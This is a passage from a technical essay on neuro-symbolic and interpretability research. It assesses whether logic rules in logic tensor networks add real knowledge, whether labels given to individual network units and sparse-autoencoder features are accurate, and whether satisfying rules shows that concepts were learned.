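The knowledge base already contains such labels, because Donadello and Serafini count every pair of boxes without the label "drive" as a negative example. So the rule mostly repeats negative examples the LTN already has and gives them more weight. Human knowledge determines which ones it repeats. I suspect that an LTN without rules would have gained about as much from extra weight on the same examples, which would be easy to test.

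Knowledge about likely combinations can also be statistical rather than logical. LKD, a rival method, used counts of which objects and relations occur together in the training data and in Wikipedia. It reached 74.65% on the task in the table, level with the LTN without rules and 2.5 points below the LTN with rules. LKD did better when the system had to find the objects itself, but it used a more recent object detector.

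### Training the detector as well

A rule can change what a convolutional network detects only if training on the rule also adjusts the network's weights. In *Faster-LTN*, Manigrasso, Miro and colleagues (2021) replaced the layer that assigns classes in the detector Faster R-CNN, a successor of Fast R-CNN, with an LTN. The LTN receives features from the network instead of finished class scores, and training on its loss also adjusts the convolutional layers.

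They compared it with the ordinary detector by mean average precision, which is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over all classes and given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Rules | Faster R-CNN | Faster-LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | No object has two classes | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| PASCAL-Part | The same, plus parts and wholes | 35.1 | 41.2 |
| PASCAL-Part, half the training images | The same, plus parts and wholes | 28.5 | 32.8 |

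Manigrasso and colleagues attribute the large gain of 11.2 points to the LTN's larger and more flexible classifier, not to logic. They also considered whether the gain came from Faster-LTN's loss, which gives more weight to objects the network gets wrong. When they gave Faster R-CNN a similar loss, its score fell to 59.2.

The rules for PASCAL VOC could hardly have added much knowledge, because they restore a constraint that the ordinary detector already had. Faster R-CNN ends in a softmax layer, so raising the probability of one class lowers the probability of the others. Faster-LTN removes that layer and scores each class separately. It then needs 190 rules, one for each pair of the 20 classes, to specify that no object belongs to both classes in a pair, such as cat and person.

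The part-whole rules do contain knowledge, and they might have helped on PASCAL-Part. But the paper reports no Faster-LTN trained on that dataset without the rules, so the gain of 6.1 points could also come from the larger classifier. Halving the training images reduced the gain to 4.3 points, although one would expect the gain to grow if the rules were replacing missing labels.

### Classes with no training images

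Zero-shot learning should suit logical knowledge well, because the system has no labelled images of the classes it has to recognise and instead receives a list of attributes for every class. A network trained without images of zebras might recognise one from "striped" and "has hooves" if it has learned those attributes from other animals.

An ordinary LTN can't do this, since it needs a separate predicate for each class, with weights learned from examples of that class. Martone, Manigrasso and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOtypical Logic Tensor Networks (PROTO-LTN) for Zero Shot Learning*, replaced these predicates with a single one, "is of class". A small network turns each attribute list into a vector, the class's prototype, and the truth value depends on the distance $d$ between the image's vector and the prototype:

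$$\mathrm{isOfClass}(x, l) = e^{-\alpha d^2}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A new class needs only an attribute list to get a prototype.

The knowledge base contains only the information that each training image belongs to its own class and to no other, and the features come from a pretrained network. Martone and colleagues show that the logical method in its basic form is equivalent to DEM, an earlier method that does not use logic, and the two score within about a point of each other on all three standard datasets. They present the logical version as a starting point to which others can add knowledge.

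Manigrasso, Morra and Lamberti (2023), in *Fuzzy Logic Visual Network (FLVN)*, trained the convolutional network together with the Logic Tensor Network (LTN) and added rules about groups of classes, such as "a zebra is an ungulate", which they took from WordNet. Other rules are that images of the same class have the same attributes, and that some images lack some of their class's attributes.

FLVN did far better than PROTO-LTN, but its design differed as well as its rules, so the rules may not account for all of the gain. Manigrasso and colleagues left a full test of FLVN's individual rules to later work. They observed that the WordNet groups helped only a little, because related classes tend to end up close together anyway. Allowing for missing attributes helped more.

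### FLPN and its six axioms

FLPN, the Fuzzy Logic Prototypical Network, combines PROTO-LTN's prototypes with more rules than FLVN had. It also has an attention mechanism that searches the image for each attribute separately. Manigrasso and colleagues train it on six axioms.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Labels | Every training image belongs to its labelled class |
| Exceptions | For every class, some image fits the description with 15 attributes left out |
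| Attributes | An image has those attributes of its class that the attention mechanism finds in it |
| Groups | If an image shows a zebra, it shows an ungulate |
| Similarity | If two images have similar features, a class contains both or neither |
| Dissimilarity | No class contains two images with very different features |

Only the groups come from an outside source of facts. The attribute lists are also human knowledge, but rival methods use such lists too. The last two axioms are general guidelines for arranging images and contain no facts about zebras or birds in particular.

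The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on classes with training images, $S$, and classes without them, $U$:

$$H = \frac{2US}{U+S}$$

$H$ is low if either accuracy is low. PROTO-LTN correctly classified 83.7% of test images from familiar animals but only 32.0% of those from new ones, giving an $H$ of 46.2. The next table gives $H$ for animals (the AWA2 dataset), birds (CUB) and scenes (SUN). The figures for FLVN and FLPN are means over three runs, and those for the other methods are their published results. CoAR-ZSL and CSDR are recent competing methods that use no logical rules.

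| Method | Animals | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 45.1 | 29.2 | 25.6 |
| PROTO-LTN | 46.2 | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| FLVN | 73.1 | 71.5 | 39.0 |
| FLPN | 74.5 | 74.5 | 44.8 |
| CoAR-ZSL | 73.2 | 74.0 | 43.4 |
| CSDR | 74.6 | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| FLPN with a transformer | 81.9 | 70.0 | 56.1 |
| CoAR-ZSL with a transformer | 82.0 | 74.4 | 61.0 |

FLPN's mean score was 1.4 points higher than FLVN's on animals and 5.8 points higher on scenes. The gains of 2.5 and 5.9 reported in the paper's text come from comparing figures that the table labels as the best of three runs (76.61 for animals and 45.00 for scenes). In nearly every FLPN cell, however, the "best" figure is exactly one standard deviation above the mean. That would rarely happen with three runs, so these figures are probably not the results of real runs.

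Other figures are also inconsistent. The text gives accuracies of 70.79% on new animals and 88.21% on familiar ones, but their harmonic mean is 78.5, not the stated 76.61. The mean accuracies in the table give a harmonic mean of 75.8 for animals instead of 74.5, which would make the gain over FLVN 2.7 points. The text gives 38.86% for new scenes, but the table gives that figure for familiar ones. FLPN is probably better than FLVN, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the gain on animals.

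The gain was largest on scenes, where FLPN had no axiom about groups because no hierarchy was available, so facts from WordNet can't explain that gain. It might be explained by either the attention mechanism or the prototypes, both of which are new since FLVN.

FLPN is weaker on birds. It identified 72.7% of the test images when all of them came from new species, while CoAR-ZSL identified 79.2% and CSDR 80.3%. Manigrasso and colleagues suggest that CoAR-ZSL's loss separates fine details of birds better than their attribute axiom does.

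CoAR-ZSL is an especially useful comparison because FLPN's attention mechanism closely follows it. CoAR-ZSL trains its attributes with a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give matching items similar vectors and other items different ones. FLPN scores slightly higher on all three datasets with a convolutional network, but with a transformer the two methods are level on animals and CoAR-ZSL is about five points ahead on scenes. An ordinary loss clearly competed with FLPN's axioms, although the methods differ in too many ways to isolate the axioms' effect.

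### Which axioms did the work

Manigrasso and colleagues also trained FLPN on the labels alone and then added the other axioms step by step. The table again shows the harmonic mean.

| Axioms | Animals | Birds | Animals, transformer | Birds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.8 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 70.3 |
| + exceptions | 71.7 | 75.1 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| + attributes | 72.7 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 72.9 |
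| + groups | 73.1 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 72.8 |
| + similarity and dissimilarity | 74.5 | 75.1 | 84.9 | 72.1 |

(Two of these numbers don't match the accuracies printed next to them. The 68.8 should be 69.6, and the last 72.1 should be 74.5.)

The exceptions axiom made the largest difference in three of the four columns. On birds with a convolutional network, it accounts for the entire improvement, since the score is 75.1 with either two axioms or all six. The axiom about groups changed the score by less than a point in every column, raising it in two and lowering it in two. In the main results, the harmonic mean varied by about a point between runs on these two datasets, so the groups axiom may have no effect.

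This test only partly separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the network's design. Adding the attribute axiom also added the part of the network that represents attributes, and adding the group axiom did the same for groups. The exceptions axiom and the last pair of axioms needed no new parts, so comparing results before and after adding them is fairer. The order also matters, because a later axiom can only make improvements that earlier ones haven't already made.

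The step that helped most was hiding 15 attributes at random. This prevents the network from depending too much on any of them, much like the familiar technique of dropout does with neurons. The axiom is more lenient than plain dropout because only one image per class has to fit. But the attributes could also have been hidden without using LTNs.

### Axioms that turn into known losses

For some of the axioms, Manigrasso and colleagues work out the likeness to ordinary losses themselves. FLPN computes the truth value of "image $x$ belongs to class $l$" from the cosine similarity between the image's vector $f(x)$ and the class prototype $p_l$:

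$$\mathrm{isOfClass}(x,l) = \frac{e^{\delta \cos(f(x),\,p_l)}}{\sum_s e^{\delta \cos(f(x),\,p_s)}}$$

The sum runs over all the classes, and $\delta$ is 50. If there were only two classes, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.75, the first would get a truth value of $1/(1+e^{-2.5}) = 0.92$.

In the version of FLPN that works with logarithms, "for all" is an average of logarithms, so maximizing the truth of "every image belongs to its labelled class" means maximizing the average logarithm of this fraction. The original prototype networks had the same objective, which is a variant of InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss. The numerator in InfoNCE usually compares two versions of the same image, but here it compares an image with its class prototype.

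The attribute axiom gives "the image has this attribute" a truth value of $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the image's vector for the attribute and the attribute's prototype. The logarithm of this value is $-\beta d$, so making the axiom truer means reducing the distance. Earlier zero-shot methods such as DEM minimised the same kind of loss, apart from a constant factor. The similarity and dissimilarity axioms also act as contrastive terms, since they draw similar images to the same prototype and keep very different ones apart.

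The sceptic is largely right about these axioms. If the formula and the ordinary loss are the same function, they give the same gradients, so the network learns the same thing from either. The logical notation may still save work, because someone who wants to add "zebras are ungulates" can write it down without designing a new loss.

The likeness is exact only with logarithms. The standard version of FLPN, which had the higher mean score on all three datasets, uses the p-mean-error to evaluate "for all". Its loss is no longer a sum of separate terms for each image, and the images that fit an axiom worst are given more weight. This could be a real contribution from the LTN framework, but it is a way of averaging errors rather than a fact about animals.

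### A comparison that would settle the point

Nobody in this line of work seems to have compared true rules with false ones. The axiom about groups would be a good place to start, because it is easy to make false. One could keep the nine groups of animals that FLPN uses, with the same number of classes in each, but assign the classes at random. A zebra might then share a group with a dolphin and a bat. The false rules would have the same form and number as the true ones and add as many terms to the loss.

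A complete experiment would train the same network on the same images in four ways: without the groups, with the true groups as logical rules, with the false groups as logical rules, and with the true groups as a second task in which the network predicts the group using the usual classification loss. Each version would need equal tuning effort, because Manigrasso and colleagues say that their approach needs more tuning than its rivals. Running each version ten times, as Donadello and Serafini did, would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

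If false groups helped as much as true ones, the benefit would come from regularization. If true groups helped more than false ones but no more than the second task, the knowledge would matter, but logic would be one of several ways to supply it. The results would favor LTNs in particular only if the logical rules also beat the second task. The comparison should be repeated with a tenth, half and all of the labels, because rules are most likely to help when labels are scarce.

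## Are the names given to units true of them?

In a logic tensor network, researchers name the predicate "Cat" before training and can use labelled boxes to check whether the name is accurate. They name a hidden unit after training, with no list of correct answers to check it against. The name can be wrong because the network spreads the concept over many units, so that no single unit represents it, or because the unit responds to something that the name describes badly.

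### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection assumes that single units are worth naming. An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random weighted combinations of units, which cast doubt on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues tested it by rotating a layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of all the units in the layer.

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for tails and one for wheels, with activations $t$ and $w$. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new units:

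$$r_1 = \frac{t - w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{t + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A photograph of a tail ($t = 1$, $w = 0$) gives the new units values of 0.71 and 0.71, and a photograph of a wheel gives them −0.71 and 0.71. The second new unit has the same value for both, so neither name fits it. A later layer can still recover $t$ and $w$ exactly from the two new units together.

When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The researchers also retrained the layers above on each set of channels, and accuracy was almost the same with the ordinary channels (51.9%) as with the rotated ones (51.7%).

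The loss of detectors is good evidence that training favours the directions of single units over random directions. This is probably because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a unit and a combination of units aren't interchangeable during training.

But the rotation test doesn't show that every concept has a unit of its own. Suppose the network represented tails with five units. Each of the five might still pass the lenient IoU test for "tail", and a random rotation would mix them with the other 251 and destroy the match. We would see the same kind of drop whether a concept had one unit or five.

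### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for concepts in combinations of units. Their method represents a concept as a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer, and learns the weights. Network Dissection is the special case in which one filter has all the weight. *Net2Vec* also has a version that uses only a few filters, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommend using 16 for objects. This suggests that one filter is often not enough.

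A combination of units can always fit its training images at least as well as its best single unit, just as a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a short one. Comparing the combination with the single unit is therefore informative only on new images.

In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) changed the activations and measured the effect on the network's output. They worked with the first fully connected layer of VGG16 and treated each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a concept. For each class, they recorded which units were active on its images and averaged the patterns into a vector. Then they made four kinds of change to the activations for 50,000 new images.

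| Change to the layer | Average change in the probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| Raise the unit most often active for the class | +0.000001 |
| Raise a random unit | −0.0000007 |
| Keep only the units with high values in the class's vector | +0.193 |
| Keep a random set of units of the same size | +0.000004 |

Gu and Tresp conclude that concepts correspond to directions and not to individual units. The third row shows that the pattern as a whole matters, because a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. The first row is weaker evidence, because the unit most often active for zebras may be active for nearly everything, and so not necessarily one that anyone would name "zebra". The comparison is also uneven, since one change affects a single unit out of thousands, while the other can affect most of the layer. A fairer test would raise a unit with a high IoU with the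 concept.

The opposite problem is a unit with several meanings. Zhou and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, such as eggs. "Horses and dogs" might be a broader concept, such as four-legged animals, but jets and eggs seem to share only their appearance, so it is harder to see what a visual system would gain from grouping them. Mu and Andreas also found units that respond to unrelated things. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, point out that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since single neurons in the brain also respond to several independent stimuli.

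### What happens when a unit is deleted

Deleting a unit, by setting its activation to zero, tests whether the network uses it. In 2018, Ari Morcos and others at DeepMind reported that how strongly a unit favoured one class poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy depended on that unit. Bolei Zhou, David Bau and others replied that overall accuracy does not reflect the damage to individual classes. In their experiments, deleting one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on a few classes.

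Both results can be true. If deleting a unit from a network with 1,000 classes lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on two classes and has no effect on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. A test of whether a unit named "snow" does what its name suggests should therefore measure accuracy on ski slopes and glaciers, not the average over all classes.

Deletion experiments also need a control. Bai and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. When they deleted the units labelled "pink" or "purple", which made up 30% of one layer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 24.3%. They conclude that the network relies on a spurious link between these colours and certain kinds of land. But deleting 30% of a layer could lower accuracy a lot whatever the units' labels, and they didn't report deleting an equal number of other units from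 this network.

They did include such a control for another satellite network. They removed the 59% of a layer's units whose labels had little in common with those of other units, then retrained the classifier on the rest. Accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as before, while removing the same number of random units lowered it to 70.0%. This suggests that the labels carry some information about which units matter. It doesn't show that any label is correct, because the selection depended on whether units shared a label, not on whether the label was accurate.

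### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that combine many units, one could search for those directions and name them instead. Sparse autoencoders are now the most common way to do this. An autoencoder takes a layer's activations $a$, converts them into a longer list of features $h$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b), \qquad \hat a = W_d h, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

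The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so training favours descriptions in which only a few features are active.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three concepts. Snow activates the first unit, cars activate the second, and dogs activate both, so the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to both snow and dogs, so no single word fits it. An autoencoder with three features can give each concept its own feature. It could rebuild the activations for a photograph of a dog, (0.71, 0.71), from "snow" at 0.71 and "car" at 0.71, with a total activity of 1.42, or from "dog" at 1. The penalty on total activity favours the correct feature, "dog".

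But a photograph of a car in light snow might produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would describe it as a dog. The method depends on concepts rarely occurring together, and it can't recover a distinction that the layer has lost.

Issa and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders have separated features that shared units. Evidence that people can name the separated features is more mixed. Meissen and colleagues' labels for autoencoder features predicted activations better than chance, but not nearly as well as their labels for face features with a known meaning.

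Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object to this kind of score because it mixes up the quality of the feature with that of the label. A low score may mean that the feature has no simple meaning or that the program described a good feature badly. Their work concerns language models, but the objection applies equally to images. They also report little agreement among researchers on which benchmarks to use.

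Researchers could test whether a unit, a combination of units or an autoencoder feature best represents a concept by fitting all three on one set of images and comparing how well they detect the concept in another. They could then remove each from the same network and check whether accuracy drops on the classes that depend on the concept and not on others. Each removal would need a control that changes the layer's activations by the same amount in a different direction. Otherwise, whichever removal changed the activations most would tend to look the most important.

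### Why the most activating images mislead

The usual way to check a unit's name is to show people the images that activate the unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of the activating images that contain the concept.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show cats. A unit is active on ten photographs, all showing cats in cardboard boxes. Raters shown those ten will agree that "cat" fits, so the label's recall is 100%. But the unit is inactive on the other 90 cat photographs, so the IoU between "active" and "cat", counted in whole images, is 0.10, and the correlation is 0.30. A label such as "object" would also have perfect recall, but we would learn nothing from it about when the unit is active.

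Top images can also make a meaningless direction look meaningful. In the rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a random combination of units whose most activating images consistently showed heads. The combination's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single head unit.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect comes from its top images in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the channel.

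| Images included, starting with the most activating | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

MILAN bases each description on 15 images, so the description covers about a quarter of one percent of what an average unit does, even though each of those images matters about nine times as much as an average image.

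The figures may overstate the importance of weak activations. If a unit had an activation of 0.4 on every image, setting it to zero would affect every image, even though the unit would contain no information and a constant could replace it. Setting the unit to its average instead of zero would separate this effect from the effect of its variation.

Weak activations may also have a different meaning from strong ones. In the same network, unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and moderately to dogs and similar animals. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all miss the response to dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds across its whole activation range, and different kinds of bird activate it to different degrees.

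There is still a case for concentrating on strong activations. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions rather than single units, and argue that only activations at the extreme end of the distribution reliably signal a concept. This is compatible with Oikarinen and Weng's result, because strong activations may be the easiest to name even if most of a unit's effect comes from weaker ones. The name "snow" would then be accurate for very high activations of unit 136 but not for the unit as a whole.

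### Predicting activations from a label

A stricter test is to predict the unit's activation on new images using only its label. Oikarinen and Weng designed their labels for this purpose. A linear explanation gives each concept a weight, and the predicted activation for image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image. With the made-up explanation "3 × snow + 1 × dog", a photograph that certainly shows a dog and no snow gets a prediction of 1, one with only snow gets 3, and a dog in the snow gets 4. A formula such as "snow OR dog" can't express that difference.

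The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well a text matches an image. The program fits the weights to all activations in 70% of the images and penalises explanations with many concepts. It then builds a short list by adding one concept at a time, stopping when another would improve the explanation too little or the list has ten.

The test uses 20% of the images, all held out from fitting. A second SigLIP model estimates which concepts are present, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Oikarinen and Weng use a different model because the first might repeat an error about what a word means, which would inflate the score. The scores are averages over units in the second-to-last layer.

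| Network and training images | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, human labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, places | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, small photographs | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Linear explanations scored highest in every comparison, but they could use more words to describe each unit. On the ResNet-50, they used between four and five concepts on average. Limiting them to one concept lowered their score from 0.38 to 0.24, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Most of their advantage on that network therefore came from using several concepts, which also suggests that one word is not enough to describe many units.

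Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's real activations with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. If $L$ is the network's loss on an image, the score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum \lvert L_{\text{predicted}} - L_{\text{real}} \rvert}{\sum \lvert L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{real}} \rvert}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and replacing the unit with its average, which requires no label, scores 0. On the ResNet-50, linear explanations with SigLIP scored 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014. Even with the best labels, the disturbance to the network's loss was 93% as large as with no label.

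Oikarinen and Weng suggest that low scores could have three causes: the units have no simple meaning, the explanations are poor, or the model that makes the predictions is poor. They believe that much of the problem lies in the units. A check on features whose meaning is known, like the one Meissen and colleagues ran, would help separate these causes.

### Testing a label with generated images

CoSy, by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, tests a unit's label without needing labelled photographs. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and CoSy compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One of its scores, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does, so a useless label would score about 0.5.

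Generated images can reveal that a label is too broad. If a unit responds only to cats in cardboard boxes and its label is "cat", most of the generated cats will fail to activate it. Generated images are much worse at revealing that a label is too narrow. If a unit responds to cardboard boxes and its label is "cat in a cardboard box", the label passes because every generated image contains a box. Showing people the unit's top images has the opposite weakness, so a label should pass both tests.

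The generator can also introduce errors. If it draws striped tails badly, a correct label may fail, and if the unit responds to some peculiarity of generated images, a wrong label may seem to be confirmed. In Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues used generated images to help choose among candidate labels. This raised the average human rating only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, and made no difference in the first layer they tested.

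### Half a million human ratings

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which images contain the concept in a unit's label, using images from the unit's whole range of activations. The score is again the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation.

Having three people check 50,000 images for a single label is expensive, at about $600. But most concepts are so rare that a small random sample might not contain a single example. The study therefore used SigLIP to guess which images would affect the correlation most, and showed people those images more often. To prevent bias, the calculation gives these images less weight, so an image with ten times the normal chance of selection counts one tenth as much.

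When few images show a concept, raters' wrong "yes" answers can far outnumber their correct ones. The researchers estimate that a paid rater is wrong 23% of the time. (An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the rate at 13%, based on five units with clear concepts.) If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard and one person checks them all, an error rate of 23% produces about 38 correct "yes" answers and 11,500 wrong ones.

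A majority vote helps too little, so the study combines the ratings using Bayes' rule. Suppose that 5% of images contain the concept and that two of three raters say "yes". The probability that the concept is present is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 + 0.95 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.15$$

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. The calculation can start from 5% for every image or from SigLIP's estimate for each image.

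The main study covered 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, each labeled by five methods. Three people rated each of 180 images per label, for a total of 540,000 ratings costing $2,160. Among the methods, INVERT picks the class name that best separates active from inactive images, and MAIA is a language model that can examine, generate and edit images before it writes a label. Linear explanations were limited to one concept each.

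| Method | ResNet-50, starting from 5% | ResNet-50, starting from SigLIP | Transformer, starting from 5% | Transformer, starting from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

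Linear explanations come first in every column. For both networks, their advantage over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant when the scoring starts from SigLIP's estimates, but not when it starts from 5%. SigLIP also helps choose the labels for linear explanations, so using it again in the scoring could repeat the same errors in both steps, as Oikarinen and Weng warned in 2024. The columns that start from 5% are therefore safer for ranking the methods.

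A separate check, which used no human ratings, supports the ranking. The researchers found the unit whose label was closest to the name of a class the network had never learned, then measured how well that unit detected the class. On ten classes of small photographs, the average AUC was 0.787 with linear explanations, 0.763 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 with INVERT and 0.697 with Describe-and-Dissect. But on places, linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied (0.727 and 0.726).

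How well Describe-and-Dissect did depended on the test. It clearly beat CLIP-Dissect when raters saw only the top ten images, but when they saw images from the whole range, it did no better on the ResNet-50 and worse on the transformer. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to overly specific labels, because methods that look only at top images tend to describe details those images happen to share. The same laboratory developed linear explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, so the study is not simply a case of researchers favouring their own work.

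The best correlations are around 0.2, which means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors lower the correlations somewhat, as does comparing a yes-or-no concept with a continuous activation. Even so, a reader usually can't use a label such as "snow" to predict when a unit will be active.

### One word that beat every method

Another way to test labels is to have a program score how similar they are in meaning to descriptions that people wrote for the same units. The collection behind MILAN contains many such descriptions. Bai and colleagues found that giving every unit the label "depictions" scored higher than any of the labelling methods they compared.

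They suspect that the human descriptions are too noisy and that people disagree too much. Under those conditions, a vague label can score higher than a specific one. Suppose a specific label scores 0.9 when it matches a person's description and 0.2 when it doesn't, while the vague label "depictions" always scores 0.5. The specific label has the higher average only if it matches more than 43% of the time. If three people describe the same unit as "leaves", "green things" and "garden photographs", even a correct label may not match that often.

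Bai and colleagues conclude that the collection is an unreliable source of correct answers. This also weakens the evidence in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that MILAN's phrases are closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's words. A method can move closer to the average description by becoming vaguer. The people who wrote the descriptions saw only top images too, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that a label holds for the rest of the unit's range.

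Every benchmark for unit labels should include two baselines, one that gives every unit the same label and one that randomly shuffles the labels among units. A constant label can't help anyone tell the units apart. If it scores well, or if shuffling hardly lowers the score, the benchmark is measuring something other than accuracy.

### Different images, different names

A unit's label also depends on the images and words available to the program. Network Dissection can use only Broden's words, which suit a network trained on places. In Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 comparison, the method's correlation was 0.20 for such a network and 0.12 for one trained on ImageNet, though the networks' designs also differed.

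The choice of images can produce names that have nothing to do with the network's task. In the satellite network, 42% of the units in one layer got labels related to "fishing". Deleting all of them left accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. Bai and colleagues had found the labels using a mixture of satellite images, ImageNet photographs and Broden images. Perhaps these units respond to some ordinary photographs but are never active on satellite images. If so, "fishing" could fairly describe their behaviour on that mixture without helping to explain how the network recognises a river or a forest.

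Researchers should therefore state which set of images a label is supposed to hold for. They can test the label by repeating the labelling with different images and a different word list. If "snow" becomes "white background" when the images change, the first label reflected the original images as much as the unit.

### Changing the image, then the unit

Correlation can't separate concepts that nearly always occur together. If almost every skier in the test images is on snow, "snow" and "skiing" will predict a unit's activation about equally well. Researchers could separate such concepts by editing images. For a unit named "tail", they could remove the tail from a photograph of a cat and leave the rest unchanged, or add a tail to an animal that lacks one. They should write down the expected change in activation beforehand, and make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture as a control.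 Replacing the tail with a rope would test whether the unit responds to tails or to anything long and thin.

If the unit passes, its name is a good description of what activates it. Testing whether the network uses that response to recognise cats requires changing the unit itself. Researchers could lower the unit's activation on cat photographs to its level when the tail is missing, after predicting which class scores will fall and by how much. Setting the activation to zero would be less informative, because the later layers may rarely receive that value. Researchers would then repeat the change on other units that are equally active on the same photographs. If those changes lower the "cat" score just as much, the experiment gives no reason to think that tails in particular matter.

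## Does satisfying the rules show that the concepts were learned?

If a logic tensor network (LTN) has a predicate called Tail that satisfies every rule about tails on thousands of photographs, one can argue that the network has learned the concept of a tail. In logic, a symbol has no meaning apart from the formulas it occurs in and the objects it applies to. If the knowledge base contains everything people consider important about tails, it is hard to see what else the network should have learned. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers who combine neural networks with logic generally hold a similar view, expecting prior knowledge to make the learned concepts behave as intended.

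They reject the view that satisfying the rules shows the concepts were learned, because the rules don't fully determine what the predicates mean. If two predicates play the same part in all the rules, a network can exchange their meanings and still satisfy every rule, so training on the rules alone can't detect the exchange.

### Two networks that obey the same rule

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data are dashcam pictures labelled with the right decision, but not with whether they show a pedestrian or a red light. The table compares a network that identifies both correctly with one that labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

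| What the picture shows | Correct network's output | Other network's output | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

These are all the possible cases, so collecting more pictures with correct decisions wouldn't help. Both networks drive equally well until someone changes the rule. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians in the way. An ambulance using the second network would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

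The same problem can arise with the rule that every part of a cat is a tail or a muzzle. Suppose people have labelled the cats and their parts, but haven't recorded which parts are tails and which are muzzles. Swapping the two sides of an "or" doesn't change its truth value in classical or fuzzy logic, so a network that applies Tail to muzzles and Muzzle to tails satisfies the rule just as well as a correct one. So does a network that applies Tail to every part and Muzzle to none.

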